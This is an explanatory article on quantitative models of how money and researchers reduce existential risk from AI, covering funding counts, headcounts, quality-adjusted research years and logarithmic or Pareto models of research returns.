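# Mathematical models of how funding and researchers translate into progress on AI safety

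## The question and the quantities in it

Research on AI safety aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Part of it concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe. Since the mid-2010s, a few researchers have built mathematical models of how much a given amount of money or labour lowers that probability. Many of these researchers are close to effective altruism, a movement that compares ways of doing good by their results.

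Money and trained people are scarce, so a funder with a million dollars may have to choose between technical research, which tries to make AI systems safe, and strategy research, which tries to work out which risks matter, what to do about them and in what order. The question is which of the two lowers existential risk more.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large risks from new technology, faced a version of this choice in 2015. It picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project (*$11M AI safety research program launched*). In its call for proposals (*2015 AI Safety Grant Program*), FLI roughly forecast that half the money would go to computer science, 20 percent to policy, 15 percent to law, ethics and economics, and 15 percent to education. It gave no calculation for those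 shares and let the final ones depend on the number and quality of applications. It then recommended $1.5 million, over a fifth of the total, for a single strategy centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford.

Donors were still asking this question ten years later. In the September 2025 forum discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, someone at the grantmaker Longview described searching across technical research, field-building and policy for the best opportunities for "the marginal donor". Another participant, from the funding platform Manifund, offered guesses about why nobody had yet built a charity evaluator for AI safety, including that the value of different kinds of work depends heavily on background assumptions.

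### Technical research and strategy research

The Future of Life Institute distinguished the two kinds of work in *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, its 2017 interview with Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, both in Oxford. Its examples of technical research all aim to change how machines behave. They include Stuart Russell's work on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), Dan Weld's work on machine learning that people can explain, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agenda for aligning machine intelligence with human interests over the long term, and OpenAI's work on the problems set out in the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

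Cotton-Barratt's examples of strategy researchers are Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, who studied the international politics of AI, and the Yale bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who studied forms of global governance for it. He also counts cause prioritisation, which means deciding which problems deserve resources first. He describes it as judging which kinds of work the safety field will have plenty of and which it will lack, and steering resources accordingly. By that definition, a model that compares technical research with strategy research is also strategy research.

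FLI's category is looser than it needs to be. It includes discouraging arms races, getting separate research fields to talk to each other, and Dafoe's consulting for governments and AI laboratories, all of which aim to change what other people do. Such work may build influence, meaning a group's degree of control over how AI is developed and deployed, whereas strategy research produces knowledge. A funder can support either one without the other, for example by paying for a study of what would stop an arms race but not for efforts to gain a place in negotiations between governments.

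### From money to risk

Models of this kind cover all or part of a causal chain. Money pays for researcher-years (one researcher-year is one full-time researcher working for one year), which produce progress on a safety problem. Progress raises the chance that the field solves the problem before dangerous systems arrive, which lowers existential risk.

An example with invented numbers shows how the links combine. Suppose a researcher costs $200,000 a year with overheads, so a million dollars buys five researcher-years. Suppose also that the progress from those five researcher-years raises the chance of solving the problem in time from 40 percent to 40.01 percent, and that existential risk is ten percentage points higher if the problem stays unsolved. The million dollars then lowers existential risk by 0.01 percent of ten percentage points, which is 0.001 percentage points, or ten in a million.

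In symbols, let M be money, L researcher-years, G progress, P the chance of solving the problem in time and R existential risk. The effect of a little more money is a product of four slopes:

dR/dM = (dL/dM) × (dG/dL) × (dP/dG) × (dR/dP)

Each slope gives the change in one quantity for a small change in the quantity before it. In the example, the first slope is 5 researcher-years per million dollars. The second and third multiply to 0.00002 per researcher-year, and the fourth is −0.10, negative because solving the problem lowers the risk. The product of all four is −0.00001 per million dollars, the same reduction in risk of ten in a million.

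Because the slopes multiply, a zero anywhere makes the whole product zero. Money does nothing if there is nobody suitable to hire, and even excellent progress does nothing if it arrives after the deadline. An error in one input also changes the result by the same factor. Hazem (2026) published a calculator in April, in *What Is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, and a correction in May. He had credited the forecasting group Samotsvety with a 0.75 percent probability of AI catastrophe, but the group's 2022 estimate was 25 percent, about 33 times higher. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies, and warns that other numbers in it are probably wrong.

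Few models cover every link. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?*, a forum post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt's, presents a model that starts near the end of the chain and leaves out money. The user enters the total existential risk from AI, the share of bad scenarios that doubling the safety effort would avert, and the eventual size of the research community. The model then calculates the chance that one more person joining that community averts a catastrophe. The post's author calls the method crude and expects answers "within a few orders of magnitude of correct". That margin is wide for choosing between two grants, though perhaps narrow enough to tell a promising career from a hopeless one.

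Other calculators concentrate on the words "in time". The one in *The impact you might have working on AI safety* compares the date when a world-ending artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broadly human-level abilities or better) might appear with the date when researchers might work out how to align such a system with human aims. One person's work shifts the dates a little, which changes the odds of survival. The model treats the two dates as independent, so progress towards AGI does not speed up safety research. *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI*, which presents a calculator for technical work only, makes the same assumption. Its author concedes that the assumption is "vastly inaccurate", because advanced AI could well help with safety. One reader of that post wanted the calculator to allow for work that backfires. The request is fair, because nothing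 in the algebra forces the product to be negative, and research that made dangerous systems arrive sooner could raise the risk.

### What the next million adds

Marginal value is the extra result from one more unit of money or work, given current spending. Max Dalton's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017) describes the value of another dollar as the slope of a curve of impact against funding, taken at the current level of funding. The slope can change along the curve, so the answer to the funder's question depends on how much funding there already is.

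The numbers in this small example are again invented. Each entry is the reduction in existential risk, in chances per million, from spending one more million dollars.

| | Technical research | Strategy research |
|---|---|---|
| First million | 10 | 6 |
| Second million | 6 | 5 |
| Third million | 4 | 3 |
| Fourth million | 3 | 2 |

Suppose technical research has already received three million dollars and strategy research one million. The next million buys more in strategy research (5) than in technical research (3). Technical research still has the higher average return so far, at about 6.7 per million (20 for three million) against 6 for strategy research, and the higher figure in every row of the table. Once strategy research has its second million, the next million buys 3 in either field, so the funder could choose either.

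The values in both columns fall from top to bottom, which is what "diminishing returns" means. The usual explanation is that organisations take their best opportunities first. *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (Dalton and Cotton-Barratt, Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017) adds a second reason. Even where there is a hard limit on the money a group can use, donors seldom know where it is. Each further dollar is a little more likely to exceed the limit, so the expected value of a dollar falls gradually rather than all at once. The paper therefore argues against taking the term "funding gap" too literally, as if money were useful up to some figure and useless after it.

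All this concerns expected returns. Dalton thinks that actual returns often rise for a stretch. For example, a new laboratory might achieve little until it has hired its third or fourth person.

On how fast returns fall, Dalton quotes a rule of thumb from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that giving ten times as much might accomplish only about twice as much. If that held at every scale, impact would grow as funding to the power 0.30. Doubling a budget would then add about 23 percent to its results, and the last dollar would do 30 percent as much as the average dollar. Karnofsky offered the rule as an intuition about one range of spending, and Dalton extrapolated it to other scales. Models of research more often assume logarithmic returns, where each doubling of total resources adds about the same amount of benefit.

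Marginal value still leaves out what other people would have done. Counterfactual value is the difference between what happens with a contribution and what would have happened without it. For example, another donor might have been about to pay for strategy's second million, which is worth 5 in the table. If our funder pays for it first and the other donor moves on to the next best opportunity, worth 3, our funder has added 3. If the other donor keeps the money instead, our funder has added nothing. Dalton and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar case, in which a charity puts a gift into its reserves and so needs less from next year's donors. They expect those donors' money to do almost as much good elsewhere, provided the donors still give it away.

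FLI's 2015 call for proposals included both ideas, but not the formalism. FLI asked reviewers to rate proposals by expected positive impact per dollar, and it intended the money for research that would "otherwise go unperformed". It warned that a proposal suited to the US National Science Foundation would generally be a poor candidate for FLI's programme.

Sebastian Farquhar, another colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism, found that funding for non-technical work had not kept up with the growth of the field. He reported this in a 2017 guest post for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and the table also helps interpret it. With diminishing returns, the lag is some reason to give the next dollar to strategy research, but only if the two columns start at similar values and the money produces more researchers. Farquhar's explanation for the lag, that the pipeline for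 non-technical work is probably harder to specify and improve, means the second condition may not hold. In a comment elsewhere, he suggested that a strategy counterpart to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might be a really useful product of the new strategy centre at Oxford.

### The grant and Dalton's model

One of the Future of Life Institute's 37 grants was for building a model of these quantities. Cotton-Barratt received $119,670, less than 2 percent of the round, for the project listed as *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*. In the abstract, he promised a model of "the marginal cost-effectiveness of extra resources in AI safety". It would include diminishing marginal returns and uncertainty about both how the future will go and whether work aimed at a given future will help.

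Cotton-Barratt argued that the best use of money depends on when human-level AI arrives, what architecture produces it, and whether a better system soon supersedes the first one. He considered direct work on safety preferable if human-level AI is near, and thought theory and building up the field's abilities matter more if it is distant. Much of the project would involve estimating parameters. Existing work would supply probability distributions for the arrival date. New work would measure nearsightedness, his term for our greater ability to tell what will help in near scenarios than in distant ones, by checking how well people in the past had predicted which measures would help against coming challenges. He would also draw on expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists for their probabilities. He planned to combine all of this into one joint probability distribution over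 scenarios, then make recommendations to the AI safety community and policymakers.

Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, reported that a year into the grant Cotton-Barratt had developed informal models of the parameters likely to be crucial. He had also come to think the model needed a further division between scenarios where one actor with advanced AI gains a decisive strategic advantage and scenarios where nobody does.

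The abstract sorts work by how soon it pays off and how directly it bears on safety, but it does not contrast technical research with strategy research. Dalton's model was meant to compare the two. According to the interview, he modeled how extra money and researchers devoted to a safety problem turn into progress or solutions, partly to estimate how much an investment in strategy research reduces existential risk compared with the same investment in technical research. The interview does not describe the model further, and no public write-up appears to exist, so its equations, parameter values and any results are unknown outside the group that worked on it. Dalton's two posts on returns date from the same year and share some vocabulary with the interview, but they deal with charities in general, so treating them as the missing model would be a guess.

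FLI's one claim about how the model behaved is that technical projects fit it best because their feedback loops are clearer. As an example, it contrasts better models of reinforcement learning, which can produce safer machines, with strategic ethics research, which "may be vital" but whose effect is hard to quantify. The article quotes neither Dalton nor Cotton-Barratt in support of this claim.

These models plausibly fit technical safety research better than other safety work, but mainly for the link from researcher-years to progress. A team with a new training method can test it within months and see whether the system behaves better, which gives a modeller some evidence of how much progress an extra researcher-year produces. The test reveals much less about whether the method will be ready in time, or how much existential risk would fall if it were. Modellers must rely on judgement for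 those links, even in technical research. A good fit also isn't evidence that the work is valuable, so a funder who paid only for work the model tracks well would be choosing by ease of measurement rather than by how much the work lowers risk.

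## Counting money and researchers

The first step, from money to researcher-years, requires judgment, although it looks like the only step where a modeller can simply count. Counts for the same year differ by tens of percent depending on what people include, and changing the unit can reverse the ranking of two grants.

### Money

The history starts with the series in Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He added up the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, using rough estimates for companies.

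| Year | Spending | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | +87% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | +100% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | +60% |

In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did almost all the work on AI safety. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme in the field. Strategy budgets rose by only about 20 percent that year while the total budget doubled, so strategy's share fell by about two fifths.

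*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites two spending estimates. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours put effective altruist spending on AI safety in 2019 at about $40 million, and the philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million.

The biggest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

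The 1 November update of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders individually. Their giving adds up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, though Manifund doubts that this changes the totals much. Many entries are guesses, including the second largest for 2026, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which has not yet published a list of its AI grants. The totals leave out what companies and governments spend on their own safety staff, so they don't continue Farquhar's series, which included companies.

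Estimates differ even for a single funder in a single year. Manifund credits Coefficient Giving with $409 million for 2025, $58 million more than Coefficient's own figure, because it adds together two of Coefficient's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a scenario model of how much philanthropic money could reach AI safety strictly defined, starts from $0.41 billion a year for the entire field, about a quarter below Manifund's total for the field. An error of that size is tolerable in a model whose other inputs are uncertain by factors of ten, and it matters less than the uncertainty about what each dollar buys.

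### What a dollar buys

In 2016 several key researchers moved from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Farquhar estimated that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing, so recorded spending rose when they moved. He thought moving from a lightly funded non-profit job to OpenAI could raise a researcher's recorded cost about tenfold, while the effect on research output might be much smaller.

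Suppose, with invented salaries, that a field has ten researchers who cost $50,000 each, or $500,000 in all. Two of them take company jobs at $300,000 each. Spending has doubled to $1 million, but the field still has ten researchers. Under a model that converts dollars into progress at a fixed rate, progress would double too. That could be right, since Farquhar adds in a footnote that a researcher might conceivably be ten times more valuable at DeepMind than elsewhere. But the funding figures would be the same whether or not the two researchers became more valuable, so they can't show whether progress doubled.

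Something similar is probably happening now. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for more money for compute and for salaries that compete for top talent. Some of the new money therefore raises the pay of people who would have done safety research anyway, and some buys compute, which later models treat as a separate input. Coefficient Giving also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, researcher-years will grow more slowly than budgets, at least for a while.

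The timing of grants also distorts the dollar figures. Coefficient Giving recently granted more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Spread evenly, these grants pay for about $35 million and $23 million of work a year, but a count of commitments includes the full $138 million in the year of the decision.

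Farquhar tried to count money in the year the work took place. He assumed that the Future of Life Institute's grantees spent none of their 2015 awards that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. If he had entered the whole $7 million in 2015, that year's total would have tripled and funding would have seemed to collapse in 2016.

### Counting heads

Headcounts avoid the problem of salaries. The latest full count is Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, published that September, and there appears to be none for 2026. He listed organisations, estimated each one's full-time equivalent staff from its website, and counted 620 people in technical work and 489 in non-technical work, which he rounds to 600 and 500. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

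The table lists Apart Research, a technical safety group, twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40, so the technical total should be 580 or 610. McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21 percent a year to technical staff, but the table gives only a founding date and one staff figure for each organisation. If the fit used only these data, a group that grew from 5 people to 40 would be counted as having 40 from the start, which would overstate past staffing and understate growth.

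Readers of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* also found that it overcounted in some places and undercounted in others. McAleese had counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of the centre guessed that about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI, which would make the figure about six. Another reader, who works on technical safety in academia, objected that plenty of safety research happens at organisations that don't use the label. He suggested calling the result "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", and McAleese agreed that this was what he had measured.

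How much academic work to add depends on two weights that nobody has measured. Suppose that 50,000 academics work on AI, that one hour in fifty of their work bears on safety, and that such an hour is worth a fifth of an hour from a dedicated safety researcher. Academia then adds the equivalent of 200 people. If one hour in ten bears on safety, it adds 1,000, which is more than everyone on the technical list. A modeller who thinks the hard problems yield only to people deliberately working on them would set the second weight near zero and add almost nobody. (All these numbers are invented.)

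The "non-technical" heading is a bigger problem than the missing academics when comparing technical with strategy research. McAleese's labels place 223 of the 489 people at governance organisations, 79 at advocacy organisations and only 161 at research organisations. Most of the remaining 26 do forecasting. The labels are loose. The governance group includes both the European AI Office, a regulator, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, largely a research institute, while the research group includes Open Philanthropy, a funder. Still, much of this labour is aimed at influence rather than strategy research. The ratio of technical to strategy researchers may be closer to four to one than to the six to five of the headline figures.

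A headcount also doesn't account for differences in productivity. Kyvik's 1989 study of tenured staff at Norwegian universities found that about 20 percent of them produced half of the total output, and that the more prolific half produced almost 85 percent. People in the top fifth therefore averaged about 2.5 times the overall mean, and people in the bottom half about 0.3 times. If the 620 technical staff followed the same pattern, about 124 of them would produce half the output.

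Publication data from Norway are a weak guide to progress on AI safety, where one good idea may matter more than a dozen papers. But the skew in researchers' output still matters for estimating the marginal value of funding. If a field has already hired its strongest candidates, the next hire is likely to be less productive than average, and a model that multiplies the number of added researchers by average output will overestimate what the next grant achieves.

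### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, tried to build these differences into its unit of measurement. Its *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures programmes in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability who is at peak productivity, works now, stays in AI, and studies something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them). The model multiplies a year of work by a factor for each way it departs from this standard.

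| Factor | What counts as 1 | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 2,000 hours of research a year | In proportion to hours |
| Role | Research scientist | Professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Average machine-learning researcher | 10 for an exceptional one |
| Relevance | Adversarial robustness | 10 for trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model), 0 for work with little bearing on safety |
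| Productivity | The person's peak | Lower early in a career |
| Timing | Research done now | 20 percent less for each year of delay |
| Staying in AI | Certain to stay | The probability of still being in the profession |

Role and ability stay fixed for each person, and the other factors vary over time. The expected QARYs from one participant are therefore:

role × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × timing × staying) dt

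The integral runs from year 0 to year 60 to cover a whole career. To evaluate a programme, the modeller computes the integral with and without the programme, multiplies the difference by the number of participants, and divides by the cost in millions of dollars.

In a simple example from the Center for AI Safety, a programme costs $100,000 and reaches 100 average scientists who would otherwise do research with no relevance to safety. Each has a 1 percent chance of switching to adversarial robustness for the next 60 years, and for simplicity their work keeps its full value over time. Each participant adds 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs, so the programme adds 60. At a cost of $0.1 million, that is 600 QARYs per million dollars.

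The same method, with all the factors in use, produced these results in 2023:

| | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop on safety at a leading machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| One scientist, funded for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One PhD student, funded for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The scientist and the student both have ability 10 and switch from irrelevant work to trojans. For a full year of the scientist's time, the weights multiply to 1 × 10 × 10 = 100, and the remaining adjustments lower this to 84. For the student, the weights multiply to 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10 a year, or 50 over five years. The adjustments lower the five-year total to 8.7, because the student is early in a career and much of the work comes later.

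At these prices, a million dollars pays for two years of a scientist's time or twenty years of a student's. Spending it on students buys ten times as much by headcount, but spending it on a scientist buys about five times as many QARYs. Most of that reversal comes from the role weights, which the Center for AI Safety chose by judgement and which value a scientist at ten times a student.

The workshop's figure depends on a different assumption. The Center for AI Safety supposes that attending shifts participants' research very slightly towards safety for many years, whereas the benefits of the two funded posts stop when the funding does. The workshop also costs only about $200 per participant. If the true shift were a twentieth of what the Center assumed, the workshop would do no better per dollar than the scientist. The Center based the size of the shift on practitioners' guesses, and it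 admits that this is not a robust way to estimate such an important number. It adds that switching between two plausible views of which research is relevant could change the results by more than a factor of 1,000.

The figures per million dollars are also averages, not marginal values. The Center for AI Safety modelled a cheaper version of the workshop, with $75,000 less in prize money, and found that it would add 250 QARYs. The last $75,000 therefore bought 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per million dollars, which is less than half the average. By the Center's numbers, a funder would do better to run a second cheap workshop than to enlarge the first, if the second could attract new people.

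The 20 percent discount for delay is also disputable. The Center for AI Safety defends it by arguing that young research fields grow exponentially, so early work shapes far more of what follows. It acknowledges the opposite view, that the most useful safety research needs more advanced models than exist today. At 20 percent a year, research done eight years from now is worth about a sixth as much as research done today. The discount hardly affects comparisons among programmes that take effect immediately, but it greatly lowers the estimated value of training students.

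The Center acknowledges that the QARY framework gives no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. Strategy research can count if somebody assigns it a relevance weight, but a campaign that changed a law would not. The Center suggests that users could set a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods. Any comparison of research with influence would then depend almost entirely on that rate, and the model includes no evidence for it.

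### Yearly effort and accumulated effort

Whatever the unit, a modeller has to decide whether to enter the work done in a year (a flow) or all the work done so far (a stock). The $566 million for 2025 is a flow. Trace, a database also run by Manifund, has recorded $3.5 billion in AI safety grants dating back to 2007, which is a stock. The stock is about six times the flow, so using one in a formula meant for the other will give a badly wrong result.

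The gap between annual and cumulative spending is small in a young field and grows as the field ages. In Farquhar's series, spending from 2014 to 2016 totals $11.6 million, more than half of it from 2016.

For researchers, the flow is the headcount, since 620 full-time people supply 620 researcher-years a year. Nobody has counted the stock, but a rough figure follows if the number of researchers had always grown by 21 percent a year:

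620 × (1 + 1/1.21 + 1/1.21² + …) = 620 × 1.21/0.21 ≈ 3,600 researcher-years

Hiring 62 more people for a year would raise the annual flow of effort by 10 percent but the accumulated stock by only 1.7 percent. A model of how fast the field is moving needs the flow, while a model of how much of a problem the field has solved needs the stock. A model with logarithmic returns also needs the stock if "total resources" means everything spent to date. Many calculators use "risk reduction per doubling of effort", which is ambiguous unless the author specifies whether the flow or the stock doubles.

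Confusing annual effort with the accumulated stock has little effect on forecasts while growth is steady, because at 21 percent a year both double every 3.6 years. The confusion matters when funding jumps, because if annual effort tripled for one year, the stock would rise by only about half. Manifund's figures imply that giving will more than triple in 2026, though hiring will lag behind.

Closures also make the two measures differ. McAleese removed 25 people from his active total because MIRI's technical programme, the Future of Humanity Institute and a research group at New York University had closed. Their work still belongs in the stock, but how much of it to count is a matter of judgement, since some old research will not apply to the systems companies now build.

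QARYs don't fit either measure directly. The workshop's 360 QARYs are a discounted total of the research that participants may do over the next 60 years. Adding them to this year's 620 researcher-years would mix work already under way with work that might never happen.

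## Why returns to research are often modelled as logarithmic

To estimate how much of a problem the field has solved, a modeller needs both a measure of effort, such as the rough total of 3,600 researcher-years spent on technical research so far, and a curve that relates effort to progress. Many choose a logarithmic curve, in which each doubling of total effort produces the same gain. In the mid-2010s, Cotton-Barratt gave two arguments for this choice in a series of posts for the Global Priorities Project. He derived the curve for a single problem from ignorance about how hard the problem is, and for a whole field from the way difficulty varies among its problems.

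### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt starts with problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, proving the Goldbach conjecture or writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumes that spending D units of resources on such a problem solves it completely, and that spending less achieves nothing. D is fixed for each problem, but nobody knows it even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test for this much uncertainty, he suggests that no tenfold range should have more than a 30 percent chance of containing D.

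Someone this unsure about a problem's difficulty will have beliefs that form a smooth hump on a logarithmic scale. Cotton-Barratt replaces the hump with a flat distribution between a lower bound a and an upper bound b. Difficulty is then log-uniform, so a value between 100 and 1,000 is as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000. He admits that this approximation is crude, but in the example he plots, it is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two in the middle of the range.

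The rest is short. The logarithm of D is equally likely to fall anywhere between ln a and ln b. The chance that R units of effort are enough is the fraction of that interval lying below ln R:

P(R) = (ln R − ln a) / (ln b − ln a) = ln(R/a) / ln(b/a)

The slope of this curve is the marginal value of effort, measured as extra chance of success:

dP/dR = 1 / (R ln(b/a))

Doubling R adds ln 2 / ln(b/a), which does not depend on R, so every doubling between a and b adds the same amount. A doubling adds about 5 percentage points if difficulty spans six orders of magnitude, where ln(b/a) is 13.8, and about 10 if it spans three.

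The table applies the formulas to 3,600 researcher-years, treating technical safety as one big problem. The bounds are invented.

| | Difficulty between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years | Difficulty between 100 and 100 million researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 3,600 researcher-years are enough | 52% | 26% |
| Added by doubling to 7,200 | 10 points | 5 points |
| Added by one more researcher-year | 40 in a million | 20 in a million |

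Raising the upper bound a thousandfold only halves the value of another researcher-year. Much of the formula's appeal is that people who disagree widely about the worst case will still get similar answers. The narrower range slightly fails Cotton-Barratt's own test, because each factor of ten contains a third of the probability. The example of the million-dollar grant also assumed the figure of 20 in a million for each researcher-year.

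Replacing the range of possible difficulties with a single best guess can give a very different answer. The forum writer finm (2024) warns about this for AI alignment in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*. Suppose the rest of the world will supply 10,000 researcher-years, a campaign could add 2,000, and the best guess for the difficulty is 11,000. Anyone who treats the guess as certain will conclude that the campaign determines whether the problem is solved. If difficulty is instead log-uniform over three orders of magnitude, the campaign raises the probability of success by ln(1.2)/ln(1,000), or 2.6 percentage points. Cotton-Barratt replied that the error can also go the other way. If the best guess were 50,000, the campaign would look worthless, although under the log-uniform model it would still add 2.6 points.

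The formula fails when people know something definite about a problem's difficulty. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with a routine part that always requires 1,000 units, plus a part of unknown difficulty. Success is impossible below 1,000 units, and the probability may be concentrated just above that figure. A safety method that needs years of testing has a minimum of this kind. In another of his examples, a slow but reliable method is known to work with 100,000 units, and the only uncertainty is whether a quicker one exists. A large share of the probability is therefore at 100,000.

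Breaking the problem into parts doesn't remove the uncertainty either, because nearly all of the difficulty may lie in one part. In that case, we would learn little about how hard the whole problem is from quick progress on the others.

### After effort has failed

So far the chances describe a problem that nobody has started on. If researchers have spent R units without success, they know that D is greater than R. Cotton-Barratt cuts away the part of the box below R and scales up the remainder so that the probabilities again add to one. The chance that the next unit of effort solves the problem is then:

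1 / (R ln(b/R))

The lower bound no longer affects the probability of success. With 3,600 researcher-years already spent, the next researcher-year has an 84 in a million chance of success if the upper bound is 100,000 researcher-years, and a 27 in a million chance if it is 100 million. The next doubling of total researcher-years has a 21 percent chance of success in the first case and a 7 percent chance in the second.

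Oddly, these chances are higher than before the failure, and the result gets odder near the upper bound. A team that had failed for 50,000 researcher-years would be certain to succeed within the next 50,000, because the model allows no difficulty above 100,000. With a real problem, most people would instead conclude that they had set the upper bound too low.

A Pareto distribution avoids this because it has no upper bound. Cotton-Barratt gets to it by assuming complete ignorance about the scale of the difficulty, which leads to a power law. After R units without success, the probability that the difficulty exceeds some larger amount x is:

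P(D > x) = (R/x)^α

The next unit of effort succeeds with probability α/R, and doubling total effort succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−α). The shape parameter α sets how fast the tail thins out, and a small α means very hard problems remain likely. The table again uses R = 3,600 researcher-years.

| α | Chance from the next researcher-year | Chance from the next doubling | Total effort needed for an even chance |
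|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 in a million | 7% | 1,024 times the effort so far |
| 0.3 | 83 in a million | 19% | 10 times |
| 1 | 278 in a million | 50% | 2 times |
| 2 | 556 in a million | 75% | 1.4 times |

Setting α to 0.1 or 0.3 gives almost the same results as the boxes that end at 100 million and 100,000. Returns are also nearly logarithmic when α is small. At α = 0.1, three successive doublings add 6.7, 6.2 and 5.8 points. At α = 1, they add 50, 25 and 12.5 points, so returns to each doubling are no longer close to equal, even though the marginal formula still has R in the denominator.

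The choice of α therefore matters more than the choice between a box and a Pareto distribution. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating α from a very broad class of solved problems. This would probably overestimate α, because the sample would leave out problems that people have tried but not solved. Open Philanthropy used a related method to forecast when AGI might arrive. It put probability distributions over the time, researchers and computing power needed, chose their parameters from comparable cases and common sense, and updated them on the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

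Cotton-Barratt credits the Pareto model to Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, whose working paper on AGI appears in MIRI's *New Paper*. They were forecasting when people would have a clear idea of how much progress remained, which is slightly different from forecasting the date of AGI. They compared this to predicting when a plane starts taxiing to the runway rather than when it takes off.

This updating makes two assumptions that look doubtful for AI safety. The first is that researchers would recognise success. If a training method had made advanced systems safe, people might not know it yet, so the absence of a recognised solution would be weak evidence that the problem is unsolved. The second is that a solution exists. A modeller who doubts this can multiply every figure by the probability that the problem is solvable, and should lower that probability a little as research fails. With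 the wider box, someone who started at 50 percent would be at 43 percent after 3,600 researcher-years without a solution.

The update also depends only on total effort, but how researchers divided that effort can matter a great deal. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can think up new approaches at a cost and then divides time among them. Each approach may be flawed, in which case it never works. A valid approach produces a breakthrough at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. After a while without a breakthrough, the researcher can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

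Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, hard problems take ten times as long as easy ones, and each approach has a 50 percent chance of being valid. A researcher spends 20 units of effort and fails, where one unit is the average time to a breakthrough on an easy problem with a valid approach. If all 20 units went into one approach, the probability that the problem is hard rises only from 50 to 53 percent, because the approach was most likely flawed. If the researcher split them equally among ten approaches, the probability rises to 99 percent. The number of past researcher-years would be the same in both cases.

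Wu finds that the best policy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. In his numerical example, the researcher works on one approach until time 1.06, on a second until 2.12, on both until 2.25, and then starts a third. Failure on the second approach is evidence that the problem is hard and that the first approach deserved more time. When the researcher knows the difficulty from the start, returning to an old approach never helps.

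None of this tests whether difficulty is log-uniform, because Wu's problems have only two levels of difficulty, and the returns can then be far from logarithmic. For example, suppose an approach is known to be valid and its problem is equally likely to be easy, taking 1 unit of effort on average, or hard, taking 1,000. The chance of success is 50 percent after 10 units, 55 percent after 100 and 82 percent after 1,000. Logarithmic returns require many levels of difficulty, spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

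### A field with many problems

For a single problem, the logarithmic curve describes expected benefits. If researchers later discovered the true threshold for solving the problem, they would find that the actual benefits followed a step function. Cotton-Barratt makes a stronger claim about whole fields, which he calls the "law of logarithmic returns". He argues that in a field with many different problems, the actual benefits will grow roughly as the logarithm of the resources spent, over a reasonable range.

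Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are neither more nor less valuable than easier ones. He also assumes that the benefits are not too heavy-tailed, meaning that no one discovery is worth far more than the next best. The results then depend on how researchers choose what to work on, and he considers three rules:

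- Optimal selection takes problems in order of benefit per unit of cost.
- Difficulty-based selection takes the easiest problem first, whatever its benefit.
- Naive selection works on every unsolved problem at once, with equal resources for each.

The logarithmic law is easiest to see when researchers solve the least difficult problems first. Suppose a field has 30 problems that cost between 10 and 100 units each, and 30 that cost between 100 and 1,000. The harder batch costs about ten times as much as the easier one and yields roughly the same total benefit. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore adds about the same benefit, so total benefit grows logarithmically with spending.

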